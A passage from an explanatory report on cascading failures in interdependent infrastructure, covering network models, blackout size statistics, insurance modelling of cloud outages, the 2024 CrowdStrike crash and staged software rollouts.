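|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 87% |
| 60% | 66% | 73% |
| 40% | 50% | 63% |
| 31% | 44% | 61% |
| 20% | 36% | 66% |
| 10% | 30% | 92% |
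| 5% | 28% | More than 100% |

In a single network, a smaller core always needs fewer survivors, so the core shrinks smoothly to zero as damage increases. In the coupled pair, the share of nodes that must survive falls to 61 per cent as the core shrinks to 31 per cent of the nodes, then rises again. Below that size, each further loss increases the number of survivors the core needs, and no more are available, so the core collapses. The two cases differ because when a small core halves, the chance that a node has a link to it also roughly halves, but the chance that a node and its partner both have one falls to about a quarter.

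The collapse can also be slow to become apparent. In simulations with 128,000 nodes per network and damage just past the critical point, the core shrank very slowly over many rounds and then dropped to zero. Operators who saw losses level off like this might well believe they had contained the failure.

Hubs protect a single network against random failure by holding it together. In a coupled pair, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and Buldyrev and colleagues found that a wider spread of degrees made the pair more fragile.

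The assumption that every node needs exactly one partner is extreme, and relaxing it makes the modelled networks more robust. Havlin and colleagues report on networks in which some nodes can work alone, such as servers with an emergency power supply. The collapse was still abrupt when 80 per cent of nodes depended on the other network, but when 10 per cent did, it was gradual, as in a single network. Qian and colleagues let a node have several supporters and compare four survival rules: the node needs all of them, at least one, all but a fixed share, or all but a fixed number. Needing only one of several makes the system more robust than one-to-one dependence. An assessor therefore has to find out how many nodes have a working backup, as well as how many depend on the other network.

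### A laboratory version in superconductors

For more than a decade, nobody had produced this kind of collapse in a physics experiment. Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) did so in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, using two thin films of indium oxide, a material that carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. Within each film, current flows through a network of tiny segments. A layer between the films conducts heat but blocks electricity, so the two networks affect each other through heat.

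Each film lost its superconductivity gradually when the researchers warmed it separately. When they ran a current of about 15 microamps or more through both at once, both films lost it in a single jump. A segment that stops superconducting heats the segment opposite, which then stops too. The current in the second film takes other routes and overloads other segments, which heat the first film in return. Cooling the films back to the temperature at which they had failed did not restore them, because they recovered only at a lower temperature.

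*From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) reports the same abrupt change in a single film, where current provides the connections and heat provides the dependency. The change therefore comes from the combination of two kinds of interaction, which can both exist inside one network.

The experiments show that the mechanism is physically possible. They can't show that power grids and telephone networks behave this way, and later work on the same materials suggests some caution. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations calibrated to the experiment, in which heat weakens as it spreads. In these simulations, long-range coupling could keep the films superconducting for longer as they warmed. By contrast, long-range links usually do harm in the abstract models, where a dependency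 passes on a failure at full strength over any distance.

### When connecting networks helps

The coupled-network model includes only the harm one network can do to another, but neighbouring power grids can also absorb some of each other's excess load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a sandpile model. Grains of load fall on nodes at random, and a node that holds more than its capacity passes one grain to each neighbour, which may overflow in turn.

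The chance that a cascade would cover more than half of one network fell by 70 per cent as the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05 to 7.5 per cent. The chance rose again with further links, because they let more load spread from the other network and also added capacity, so the combined system held more load that a single cascade could release. Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on two real grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them.

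The best number of links for one grid may be bad for the region. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010) reports that sparse links between two networks make each one safer on its own but make cascades that are large in both more frequent. Two grid companies that each build links to protect their own customers could therefore increase the risk of a blackout that covers both.

Links between a grid and its communications network also help operators to stop a cascade. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested this on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They gave it a communications network of similar shape, disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random and varied how many grid nodes had a communications link.

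Under the rule used by Buldyrev and colleagues, every additional link weakened the system. Korkali and colleagues then simulated the flow of power and let a control centre use the communications network to measure overloads and reduce supply or demand where needed. Every additional link strengthened the grid in two versions of this model, one in which communications had perfect batteries and one in which communications nodes could fail in places that had lost power. Additional links weakened the grid only in a third version, in which a node's generators and customers disconnected as soon as its communications failed.

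That third version departs from normal engineering standards, but it gives an assessor something concrete to check: whether equipment keeps running or shuts down when it loses its communications. The favourable results also depend on a control centre that always chooses the best action, so they provide little evidence about software that sends out wrong commands.

### Network shape and electrical physics

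Models based on shape alone have a more basic problem with power grids, because electricity divides among all available routes according to their electrical properties rather than taking the shortest path or moving to the nearest neighbour of a failed line. The next line to fail may therefore be hundreds of miles away.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, measured how much this matters. They took 40 areas of the eastern US grid, removed up to ten nodes at a time and compared measures of network shape with the blackout that a power-flow simulator produced. The simulator uses a standard approximation in which the net power entering node i is

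Pᵢ = Σⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ)/Xᵢⱼ

Here θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each node, and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. After each failure the program recalculates every flow and finds which overloaded line will trip next. Lines with heavier overloads trip sooner. If the grid splits, the program balances supply and demand in each piece by adjusting generators, then by shutting some down, and finally by cutting off customers. The size of the blackout is the total demand that was cut off.

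One of the shape measures was connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.477 across all the simulations and only 0.210 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10 per cent caused very large blackouts.

The choice of model also affects which sites look most important. A 2009 study based on network shape argued that attacks on lightly used nodes could do disproportionate damage, and it attracted attention from government and the press. But a government that followed it would have guarded the wrong substations. In the simulator, removing the ten nodes that carried the least power blacked out an average of 5 per cent of demand, while removing the ten that carried the most blacked out 72 per cent.

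A network's shape does affect how fragile it is. When Korkali and colleagues compared five kinds of network under Watts's rule and under power flow, the order from weakest to strongest was nearly the same. But the Polish grid was much more fragile under power flow, and its decline was more gradual. A simple model can therefore help to compare designs, but an assessor shouldn't use it to estimate how much damage a particular grid can take. Both comparisons were between models, and neither tested the power-flow results against real blackouts.

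### Simulations used in practice

The easiest simulation to build is a list of rules taken from the dependency map. Aicardi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalise this approach in *A Column-Generation Approach to Length-Constrained Shortest Paths under Cascading Causal Failures*. Under each rule, the failure of one set of nodes causes another set to fail, wherever the nodes are. In their example, the loss of nodes 1 and 4 brings down 9 and 12, the loss of 4 and 9 brings down 15, and the loss of 15 brings down 13. To find the full effect of losing 1 and 4, the program applies every rule whose conditions are met and repeats until no new rule applies, by which point six nodes have failed. The method needs no probabilities and can cover power, water and software together. But it treats every effect as immediate, so an assessor has to add the hours or days that batteries and fuel would last.

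Agent-based models are useful when people's decisions determine how a failure spreads. The modeller writes a small program for each operator, company or group of customers, with rules for what they notice and do, and runs the programs together. A model of the Texas blackout could include a utility that disconnects any gas plant missing from its list of critical customers. The weakness is that many sets of rules can reproduce the same past event. A fair check is to fit the rules to one incident and see whether they also reproduce another.

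Economic input-output models work with whole industries, starting from national tables of what each industry buys from the others. If q is the list of each industry's lost output as a share of normal, c the direct damage and A the table of dependencies, then q = Aq + c. Suppose an accident directly removes 10 per cent of electricity output. For each 1 per cent of electricity lost, telecommunications loses 0.5 per cent, and for each 1 per cent of telecommunications lost, electricity loses another 0.2 per cent. In total, electricity loses 11.1 per cent of its output and telecommunications loses 5.6 per cent.

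These equations are linear, so doubling the damage always doubles the loss, and they cannot produce a sudden collapse. The tables also record only money, so they omit free inputs such as satellite timing.

| Method | Data it needs | How to check it | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network models | Nodes and links | Compare with a more detailed simulation | To compare designs, or see whether sudden collapse is possible |
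| Rule list | Dependency map, with backups | Past incidents and switch-off tests | For a first pass across several infrastructures |
| Power flow | Line limits and reactances, generation, demand, protection settings | Replay recorded blackouts | For spread within one grid |
| Agent-based | Procedures, logs, interviews, results of drills | Reproduce an incident left out of the fitting | When human decisions drive the spread |
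| Input-output | Tables of trade between industries | Measured losses after past disasters | For the economic cost of a long outage |

Validation is the field's weak point. Large cascades are rare, owners keep their data private, and each power-flow model simplifies the behaviour of generators, protective equipment and operators. The review *Network resilience* (2020) concludes that cascades between infrastructures remain hard to evaluate despite the number of models, and that listing every possible failure is impractical. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2024) notes that even a 50-node network has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of failed nodes. The review *Multilayer network science* (Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard datasets and software, and for truly predictive models.

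Nobody can simulate every combination of starting failures, so the results depend heavily on which ones are chosen. Most studies pick them at random or by position in the network. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, used nearly 1.4 million records of power outages in US counties from 2015 to 2023. For each year they marked the worst tenth of counties, scoring outages by duration times customers affected. Thirty-six counties were in that group in all nine years. They grouped neighbouring hotspots into 21 regions and turned each region into a scenario for a simulated grid with a communications network.

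Three regions, the Eastern Seaboard, the Gulf Coast and Deep South, and the Great Lakes and Upper Midwest, accounted for 54.4 per cent of the total impact, weighted by how often their counties were hotspots. In the high-impact scenarios, communications equipment failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power nodes. Ranking equipment for protection using the scenarios gave a different order from ranking it by network shape, although 12 of the top 15 items were the same.

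Real geography has limited influence on these results. The simulated grid is a standard test system with 118 power nodes that doesn't represent any of the regions. The number of hotspot counties in a region sets how many nodes fail or degrade at the start, from one to ten, and the program picks them by their position in the test network. The three regions with the most impact also have the most hotspot counties, so part of that finding follows from the set-up. Arizona and the Desert Southwest had the most persistent outages of any region but only three hotspot counties, so its scenario began with a single failed or degraded node and did little damage. Ganbold and colleagues say that the results are not predictions for any particular utility. An assessor would need the utility's own network model and outage records for individual pieces of equipment to make such predictions.

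## Estimating how large an outage could be

A simulation starts from a failure that someone has chosen, so it cannot show how often outages of each size will happen. An assessor needs records of past outages to estimate that. Most records contain many small outages and a few enormous ones, so the average, the usual summary, describes them badly. The sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large outages are much more common than they would be if sizes followed a normal distribution.

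### Heavy tails

The simplest heavy tail is a power law. Above some minimum size m, the probability that an event is larger than x is

P(size > x) = (m/x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. If α = 1, an event ten times as large is only ten times as rare. Suppose one blackout in ten exceeds 1,000 megawatts. With α = 1, one in a hundred exceeds 10,000 megawatts. If the probability fell exponentially with size instead, the figure would be one in ten billion, and nobody would need to plan for it. (Many papers quote the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1. The exponents below are tail exponents unless marked otherwise.)

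The variance of a power law is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. When α = 1, outages that affect 10,000 to 100,000 customers are a tenth as common as those that affect 1,000 to 10,000, but ten times as large, so both groups add the same amount to the mean. Each further tenfold increase in size adds that amount again, so the sum grows without limit.

An outage cannot be larger than the whole system, so the true mean is finite, but it depends on the size of the largest possible outage. With α = 1, the mean is 6.9 times the smallest outage if the largest possible outage is a thousand times the smallest, and 13.8 times if it is a million times the smallest. A record with no outages near the maximum size cannot be used to determine which limit is right. Even when α is between 1 and 2, the average of a short record is usually too low, and it jumps when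 a very large outage occurs.

### The North American blackout record

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of the reports that power companies must file after large blackouts. The distribution of blackout sizes, measured by the amount of power cut off, had a tail exponent of 0.98 on the western grid and 0.82 on the eastern one, though the eastern fit was poor.

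The western grid had 111 blackouts of at least 100 megawatts, about five a year. In long artificial histories generated from the recorded sizes, the mean blackout size was roughly 1,500 megawatts, with a standard deviation three times as large. The average for a single year came within 500 megawatts of the true mean only 15 per cent of the time, and was below 1,000 megawatts in about two years out of three. A ten-year average came within 500 megawatts only slightly more than half the time. A company that reports its yearly average will therefore usually seem to be doing well, and will occasionally seem to have become much worse, even if its grid has not changed.

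Large blackouts also make up most of the risk, if risk means probability times cost. Carreras and colleagues found that blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried almost three times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 megawatts, assuming that cost rises in proportion to the power lost. The ratio was more than ten to one when they took into account that large blackouts last longer.

Local networks show the same pattern. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) reports tail exponents from 0.73 to 1.47 for the cost to customers at five American utilities. A mainly urban utility had the lightest tail.

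The exact shape of the tail is much less certain than its heaviness. A power law makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, but other distributions can look nearly straight too. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2009) analysed 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002, of which only about 59 were large enough to belong to the tail. A power law with an exponent of 1.3, give or take 0.3, fitted those adequately. A log-normal distribution fitted about as well, and the analysis could not firmly rule out even an exponential distribution.

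That margin of 0.3 greatly changes the estimated chance of a very large blackout. The fitted tail begins at 230,000 customers. The chance that a blackout in the tail reaches 23 million customers is 1 in 100 if the exponent is 1.0, 1 in 400 if it is 1.3, and 1 in 1,600 if it is 1.6. The log-normal would give a different estimate. Extrapolating further, to an outage that could threaten civilisation, is guesswork.

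### Branching processes

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, offered an explanation of how cascades could produce such sizes. They used a branching process, a model that also describes epidemics. One part fails and causes λ further failures on average. Each of those causes λ more, so the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

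as long as λ is below 1. If each failure has a small chance of causing each of many others, the number it causes follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a cascade ends with exactly r failures is

P(r) = (rλ)^(r−1) e^(−rλ) / r!

For large r, a standard approximation for r! (Stirling's) turns this into

P(r) ≈ r^(−3/2) × (λe^(1−λ))^r / (λ√(2π))

When λ = 1, the bracket equals 1 and only r^(−3/2) depends on size, which gives a power law with a density exponent of 3/2, or a tail exponent of 1/2. When λ is slightly below 1, the bracket is too, and the power law holds until r is large enough for repeated multiplication by the bracket to matter.

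| λ | Expected number of failures | Cascades that stop at one or two | Chance of 100 or more failures | Power law holds up to about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% | Less than 1 in 10 billion | 5 failures |
| 0.9 | 10 | 56% | 1 in 57 | 190 failures |
| 0.99 | 100 | 51% | 1 in 14 | 20,000 failures |

As λ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade size grows tenfold, but the typical cascade hardly changes. More than half still stop at one or two failures, so staff who deal with everyday faults would notice little. Above λ = 1, some cascades still die out, but the rest grow until they run out of parts that can fail.

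Dobson and colleagues argued that λ rises with load. It has to be below 1 when a grid is nearly idle and above 1 when every part is at its limit, so it reaches 1 at some critical load in between. They recommended keeping λ below a chosen maximum, although the same lines then carry less power.

Engineers can estimate λ from ordinary outage records. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) used 10,942 automatic line outages that a large North American utility logged over 14 years. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and within each cascade they started a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. Of the resulting 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent stopped at the first generation. The estimate of λ was 0.28 overall, 0.13 for cascades without bad weather and 0.55 for those with it.

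The figure for bad weather probably overstates how far failures spread. A storm that brings down five lines within an hour is a common-cause failure, but the timings look the same as if one line had brought down the other four. On the other hand, an average over 14 years can hide a few dangerous hours when the system was heavily loaded and λ was close to 1.

The branching process also doesn't reproduce the blackout record exactly. At the critical point its tail exponent is 1/2, while the exponents for North American blackouts are nearer 1. Part of the difference may arise because size is measured in failed parts in the model but in megawatts or customers in the record. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006), in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*, acknowledged that the relationship between these measures was unclear.

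### Competing explanations for the tail

A branching process produces a power law over a wide range of sizes only if λ is close to 1, and a grid is unlikely to be there by chance. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, suggested that economics and engineering keep λ near 1. Demand grew by about 2 per cent a year and pushed equipment towards its limits. After each blackout, engineers strengthened the parts involved, which moved the grid back from those limits. This process is called self-organised criticality. The usual illustration is a sandpile that steepens as grains fall on it, until slides carry sand away as fast as it arrives.

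"Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts" compares 427 blackouts from 1984 to 1998 with slides in a simulated sandpile. After rescaling, the two size distributions had nearly the same shape. Both series also had a slight long-term memory, with a Hurst exponent of about 0.6 (0.5 would mean no memory). Leaving out the blackouts triggered by weather, about half of the total, made little difference. If self-organized criticality is the right explanation, spare capacity added after a blackout gives only temporary protection, because growing demand uses it up.

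But a resemblance between two series is fairly weak evidence, since other mechanisms also produce power laws. One rival theory, highly optimised tolerance, attributes them to how engineers distribute limited protective resources. The longer record of 2016 also weakened the argument about memory, because the Hurst exponent for power lost was still 0.60 on the eastern grid but 0.46 on the western one.

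In *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks*, Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026) attribute the heavy tail in outage losses to the demand a network serves, without assuming a critical point. A few cities are far larger than the rest, so a cascade that cuts off one of them causes a far larger loss. They proved, for a broad class of overload models, that if the demand at each node has tail exponent α and the loss from a cascade grows as demand to the power δ, then the loss has tail exponent α/δ. In these models, almost every extreme loss results from one node being much larger than all the others.

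*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) made the argument earlier for electricity and checked it on the German transmission grid. The figures in Clauset and colleagues are consistent with it, with tail exponents of 1.37 for the populations of American cities and 1.3 for blackouts. But the blackout exponent has a margin of error of 0.3, so the figures are also consistent with many other explanations.

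The two accounts lead to different expectations about investment. Under the inheritance account, extra capacity makes large outages rarer but generally does not change the exponent. An upgrade that halves the number of 1,000-megawatt blackouts also halves the number of 10,000-megawatt ones, and the gain lasts. To make the tail lighter, planners would have to change how demand is concentrated. Janicka and colleagues applied their theory to power, road traffic and processing networks. A cloud market in which a few providers serve most customers is similarly concentrated, but the same exponents may not apply to it.

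Blackout sizes don't follow a power law in every overloaded network. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which the distribution of sizes depended on how much spare capacity the lines had and on the rules by which overloaded lines failed. Some settings gave a power law, and others gave blackouts that were either very small or very large, with few in between. When sizes split this way, as they do in Watts's threshold model, years of small blackouts give no indication that a very large one is possible.

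### How insurers model cloud and cyber outages

Insurers have hardly any record of the outages they have to price, so they build catastrophe models, as they do for hurricanes. The modeller starts with a scenario, such as the loss of one cloud provider's largest region, then lists the policyholders that depend on that region (the footprint) and sets a range of durations. For each firm, the modeller estimates the loss per hour and applies the terms of its policy. The modeller then aggregates the losses from every policy that the same event affects. Repeating this for thousands of scenarios, each with an assumed yearly frequency, gives a curve of the chance of exceeding any given loss.

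The insured loss from an outage depends on policy terms as well as on the outage itself. Cyber policies typically pay only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, according to Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). Suppose 2,000 insured firms each lose $20,000 an hour, and their policies cover losses after the first eight hours. An eight-hour outage costs the firms $320 million and the insurers nothing. A 12-hour outage costs the firms $480 million, of which the insurers owe $160 million. A 24-hour outage costs the firms $960 million, of which the insurers owe $640 million, so doubling the outage from 12 to 24 hours quadruples the insured loss.

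Estimating the footprint is probably the weakest step, because it relies on the same incomplete dependency maps as the rest of the analysis. The footprint also makes total losses harder to limit than those from storms. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by selling policies on several continents, but this does little to limit outage losses if all the policyholders use the same provider.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, giving modellers a real outage to estimate. Parametrix, an insurer and modelling firm, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that healthcare lost the most, $1.94 billion. Estimates of insured losses were much lower.

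| Estimate of insured loss | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Stand-alone cyber policies worldwide |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | The cyber insurance industry |

The ranges overlap partly by coincidence, because they cover different groups of companies. They also depend on guesses about how long each firm was down, and on how many insurance policies cover a supplier's mistake as well as an attack. Gorelick (2024) reported that the vast majority of the damage would go uninsured. The $5.4 billion figure is therefore the better starting point for estimating the harm to society, but it is still partial because it leaves out smaller companies, public bodies, most other countries and indirect losses.

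All of these figures come from models and early estimates rather than claims paid, so their agreement does little to validate the models. CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single insured loss in the twenty-year history of cyber insurance, but that it did not come close to the extreme scenarios insurers were modelling. The outage could therefore test only the lower end of the models' range.

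### Working from a short record

The worst outage so far is a poor guide to the worst possible one. If outages are independent and the system does not change, the largest outage of the next ten years has a one in two chance of exceeding the largest of the last ten, whatever the distribution of outage sizes. If sizes follow a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that it is at least k times as large is about 1/(1 + k^α). With α = 1, the chance is one in three for an outage at least twice as large and one in eleven for one at least ten times as large, provided the system is big enough for an outage of that size.

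Ten years without an outage of a given size isn't enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that such outages happen every three or four years on average. If they happened at random at an average rate of 0.3 a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years.

Some quantities can be estimated from a few years of data. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) covers six years of storms and other events at a utility in the north-eastern United States. Averaging the logarithm of the number of outages in each large event tracked the utility's resilience to within about 10 per cent using roughly two years of data, whereas averaging the numbers themselves would have taken almost twelve. The average logarithm also gives the tail exponent, which was 1.3 overall. It was about 0.5 for events due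 mainly to weather, though there were only 29 of those, and 2.5 for events due to neither weather nor trees. An assessor should split the record by cause where there are enough events, because a long list of minor equipment faults is little help in estimating the size of storm outages.

Estimating the propagation rate λ takes less data than estimating the probability of the largest outages directly. Dobson and colleagues estimated that the direct approach can take 1,000 to 10,000 blackouts. In their simulations, 20 cascades were enough to estimate λ with a standard error of about 0.13. That is precise enough to identify a system that is far from the critical point, but not to determine how close a system is when it is near that point. With that error, an estimate of 0.86 is compatible with a true value of 0.99, which would raise the expected number of failures from 7 to 100.

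An assessor reporting on such a system can give the yearly frequency of outages above a stated size, the tail exponent with its margin of error, and a separate estimate of the physical maximum. The assessor should leave out the average loss and the average of the worst few per cent of losses. Carreras and colleagues recommend stating frequencies as counts. At the rate in their western data, there would be about 1,000 blackouts in 200 years, of which 243 would exceed 1,000 megawatts and 18 would exceed 10,000. Blackouts above 10,000 megawatts would occur every 11 years on average, but more than half of the gaps between them would be shorter than eight years.

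## Releasing software updates to millions of machines

The publisher of a software update can limit the damage from a fault by deciding how many machines receive the update before anyone knows whether it works, whereas nobody chooses how large a blackout will be. CrowdStrike did not limit the initial release of its faulty update of 19 July 2024, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

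CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can detect and block almost anything. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

New versions of Falcon go through long testing, including certification by Microsoft. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of patterns for Falcon to look for, to respond quickly to new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that these files are configuration data, not code. They did not go through the same certification, but they could still crash a machine.

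The fault dates from February 2024, when a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which programs use to pass data to one another. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that filled them supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and every early pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so Falcon never read that field. The feature passed its stress test, and its first several releases to customers went smoothly, but neither showed that the 21st field worked.

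On 19 July CrowdStrike added two patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic validator checked the file against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and accepted it. At 04:09 UTC the company released the file to all its customers' Windows machines at once. The next time a program used a named pipe, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. This out-of-bounds read returned a number that was not a valid memory address, and Falcon tried to use it as one. Windows then shut down as a safeguard. Checking the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

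CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had not yet received it. Most of the machines that already had the file crashed again before they could fetch a corrected one, because Falcon loads early when a computer starts. Someone had to start each of these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed that machine's recovery key, and some companies kept the keys on servers that had crashed too.

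Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines online with CrowdStrike's software was about 99 per cent of its usual level. That figure includes machines that never crashed, and the number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so it doesn't show how many of the crashed machines still needed repair.

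### The cascade in airlines and hospitals

No crashed computer made another one crash. The 8.5 million machines failed from one shared file, which makes this a common-cause failure.

The cascade came afterwards, inside the organisations that used the computers. Airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres lost systems. Most American airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes that the first cancellations caused, so Delta struggled to match available crews with aircraft. Some American hospitals postponed non-urgent treatment, and many family doctors in England lost access to appointments and patient records. A staged release would have limited the number of crashes. After the crashes, further damage depended on whether staff could work on paper and how quickly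 each organisation could clear its backlog.

A fault could reach AI-managed systems in much the same way, although AI did not cause this incident. (Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike says the pattern files are separate from them.) A company that supplies a model to thousands of operators can also change it for all of them at once, and the operators may have given the model control over important equipment.

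The analogy is weaker on detection, because Falcon's crashes were immediate and obvious. A faulty model might fail only on unusual inputs, while the machine it runs on looks healthy and keeps issuing bad commands. Restoring the old model would not undo those commands. But if the supplier runs the model in its own data centres, it can restore the old version without sending anyone to the customers' machines.

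### Changes since the failure

CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs when it builds Falcon, tests every field with specific values, and runs each new pattern through the program that will interpret it. It also releases pattern files in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. The staged release is probably the most valuable change, because it limits the damage even from kinds of bugs nobody anticipated.

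In 2025 Microsoft introduced a feature that lets a Windows computer download a repair in recovery mode when it cannot start normally. It also began requiring security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and it started testing a way for their products to run outside the kernel, where an error like Falcon's would usually stop one program instead of the whole machine. CrowdStrike warned in its 2024 analysis that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver.

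### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the publisher releases a change to a small share of machines and widens it only if they stay healthy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Install the exact file that customers will receive on the publisher's own machines.
2. Release it to a canary group, named after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The group should include every common combination of hardware, operating system and settings.
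3. Run automatic health checks that compare crashes and errors in this group with those on machines that still have the old version. A machine that stops reporting counts as a failure, because a crashed machine can't report its own crash.
4. Wait long enough for slow faults to appear, such as one that occurs only after a restart or during a nightly job. Then widen the release and repeat the checks.
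5. If a check fails, stop the release and return the affected machines to the old version automatically. Each machine needs its own copy of that version and a rule for restoring it after several failed starts, since a central server may be unable to reach it.

The canary group also has to be large enough. If a fault crashes a share f of machines, the chance that a group of n machines shows at least one crash is

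1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a faulty update crashes one machine in 1,000, a test group of 1,000 machines has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one crash, and a group of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. In practice the group should be larger than that, because computers also crash for other reasons, so a single crash is weak evidence that the update is faulty.

Suppose a publisher has 10 million machines and a faulty update crashes every machine that installs it. Each machine installs the update as soon as its stage opens. The four-stage plans below reach 10,000 machines, then 100,000, then 1 million, then all 10 million. The two-stage plan starts with 1 million. The last three columns give the number of machines that crash before someone stops the release.

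| Release plan | Time until the last stage opens | Stopped after 20 minutes | Stopped after 80 minutes | Stopped after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Two stages, 6 hours apart | 6 hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Four stages, 30 minutes apart | 1.5 hours | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Four stages, 2 hours apart | 6 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
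| Four stages, 6 hours apart | 18 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The four-stage plans crash 10,000 × 10^⌊D/W⌋ machines, up to the total of 10 million, where D is the detection delay, W is the waiting time between stages, and the brackets mean that D/W is rounded down. Each wait that passes before detection multiplies the number of crashed machines by ten, so the waiting time has to be longer than the detection delay. At 15 minutes of manual repair per machine, 10,000 crashes take 2,500 hours of work and 10 million take 2.5 million hours.

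CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw its file, but the machines crashed soon after receiving it, so even a short wait after releasing it to a small first group would probably have revealed the fault. Staged releases work less well for faults that stay hidden until a certain date, or that appear only when most machines have the new version and overload a shared service.

### When a patch is urgent

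If an update fixes a security flaw, a slow release leaves most machines unprotected. Publishing the fix can increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) says Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to do this.

Suppose a security patch for the same 10 million machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing every machine that installs it. Releasing it to all of them at once causes 10,000 crashes on average. Releasing it in four stages six hours apart, and detecting the fault before the second stage, reduces the average to 10 crashes, but machines wait about 17 hours for the patch on average. Waiting then does more harm than good if attackers break into more than about one in 17,000 unpatched machines every hour. With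 stages two hours apart, the threshold is about one in 5,800. These thresholds treat a break-in and a crash as equally harmful. If a break-in is ten times worse, an attack rate a tenth as high would justify releasing the patch at once.

An operator can often avoid this choice by protecting machines another way while it tests the patch, for example by blocking suspicious requests or disconnecting a service. It can also start with the machines that attackers can reach from the internet and patch the rest more slowly.

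### The PHP and Java flaws of autumn 2026

Many organisations had to make this choice on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP released fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw appeared when a request reached PHP's memory limit while PHP was still preparing data. PHP could then treat the half-prepared data as valid, which let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

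A PHP developer found the first signs of this flaw in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash servers, or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree, and nobody had yet shown how to exploit the flaw. In August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day. Calif had used AI to find the flaw and had a working attack. The fix then became the foundation's top priority and took ten weeks.

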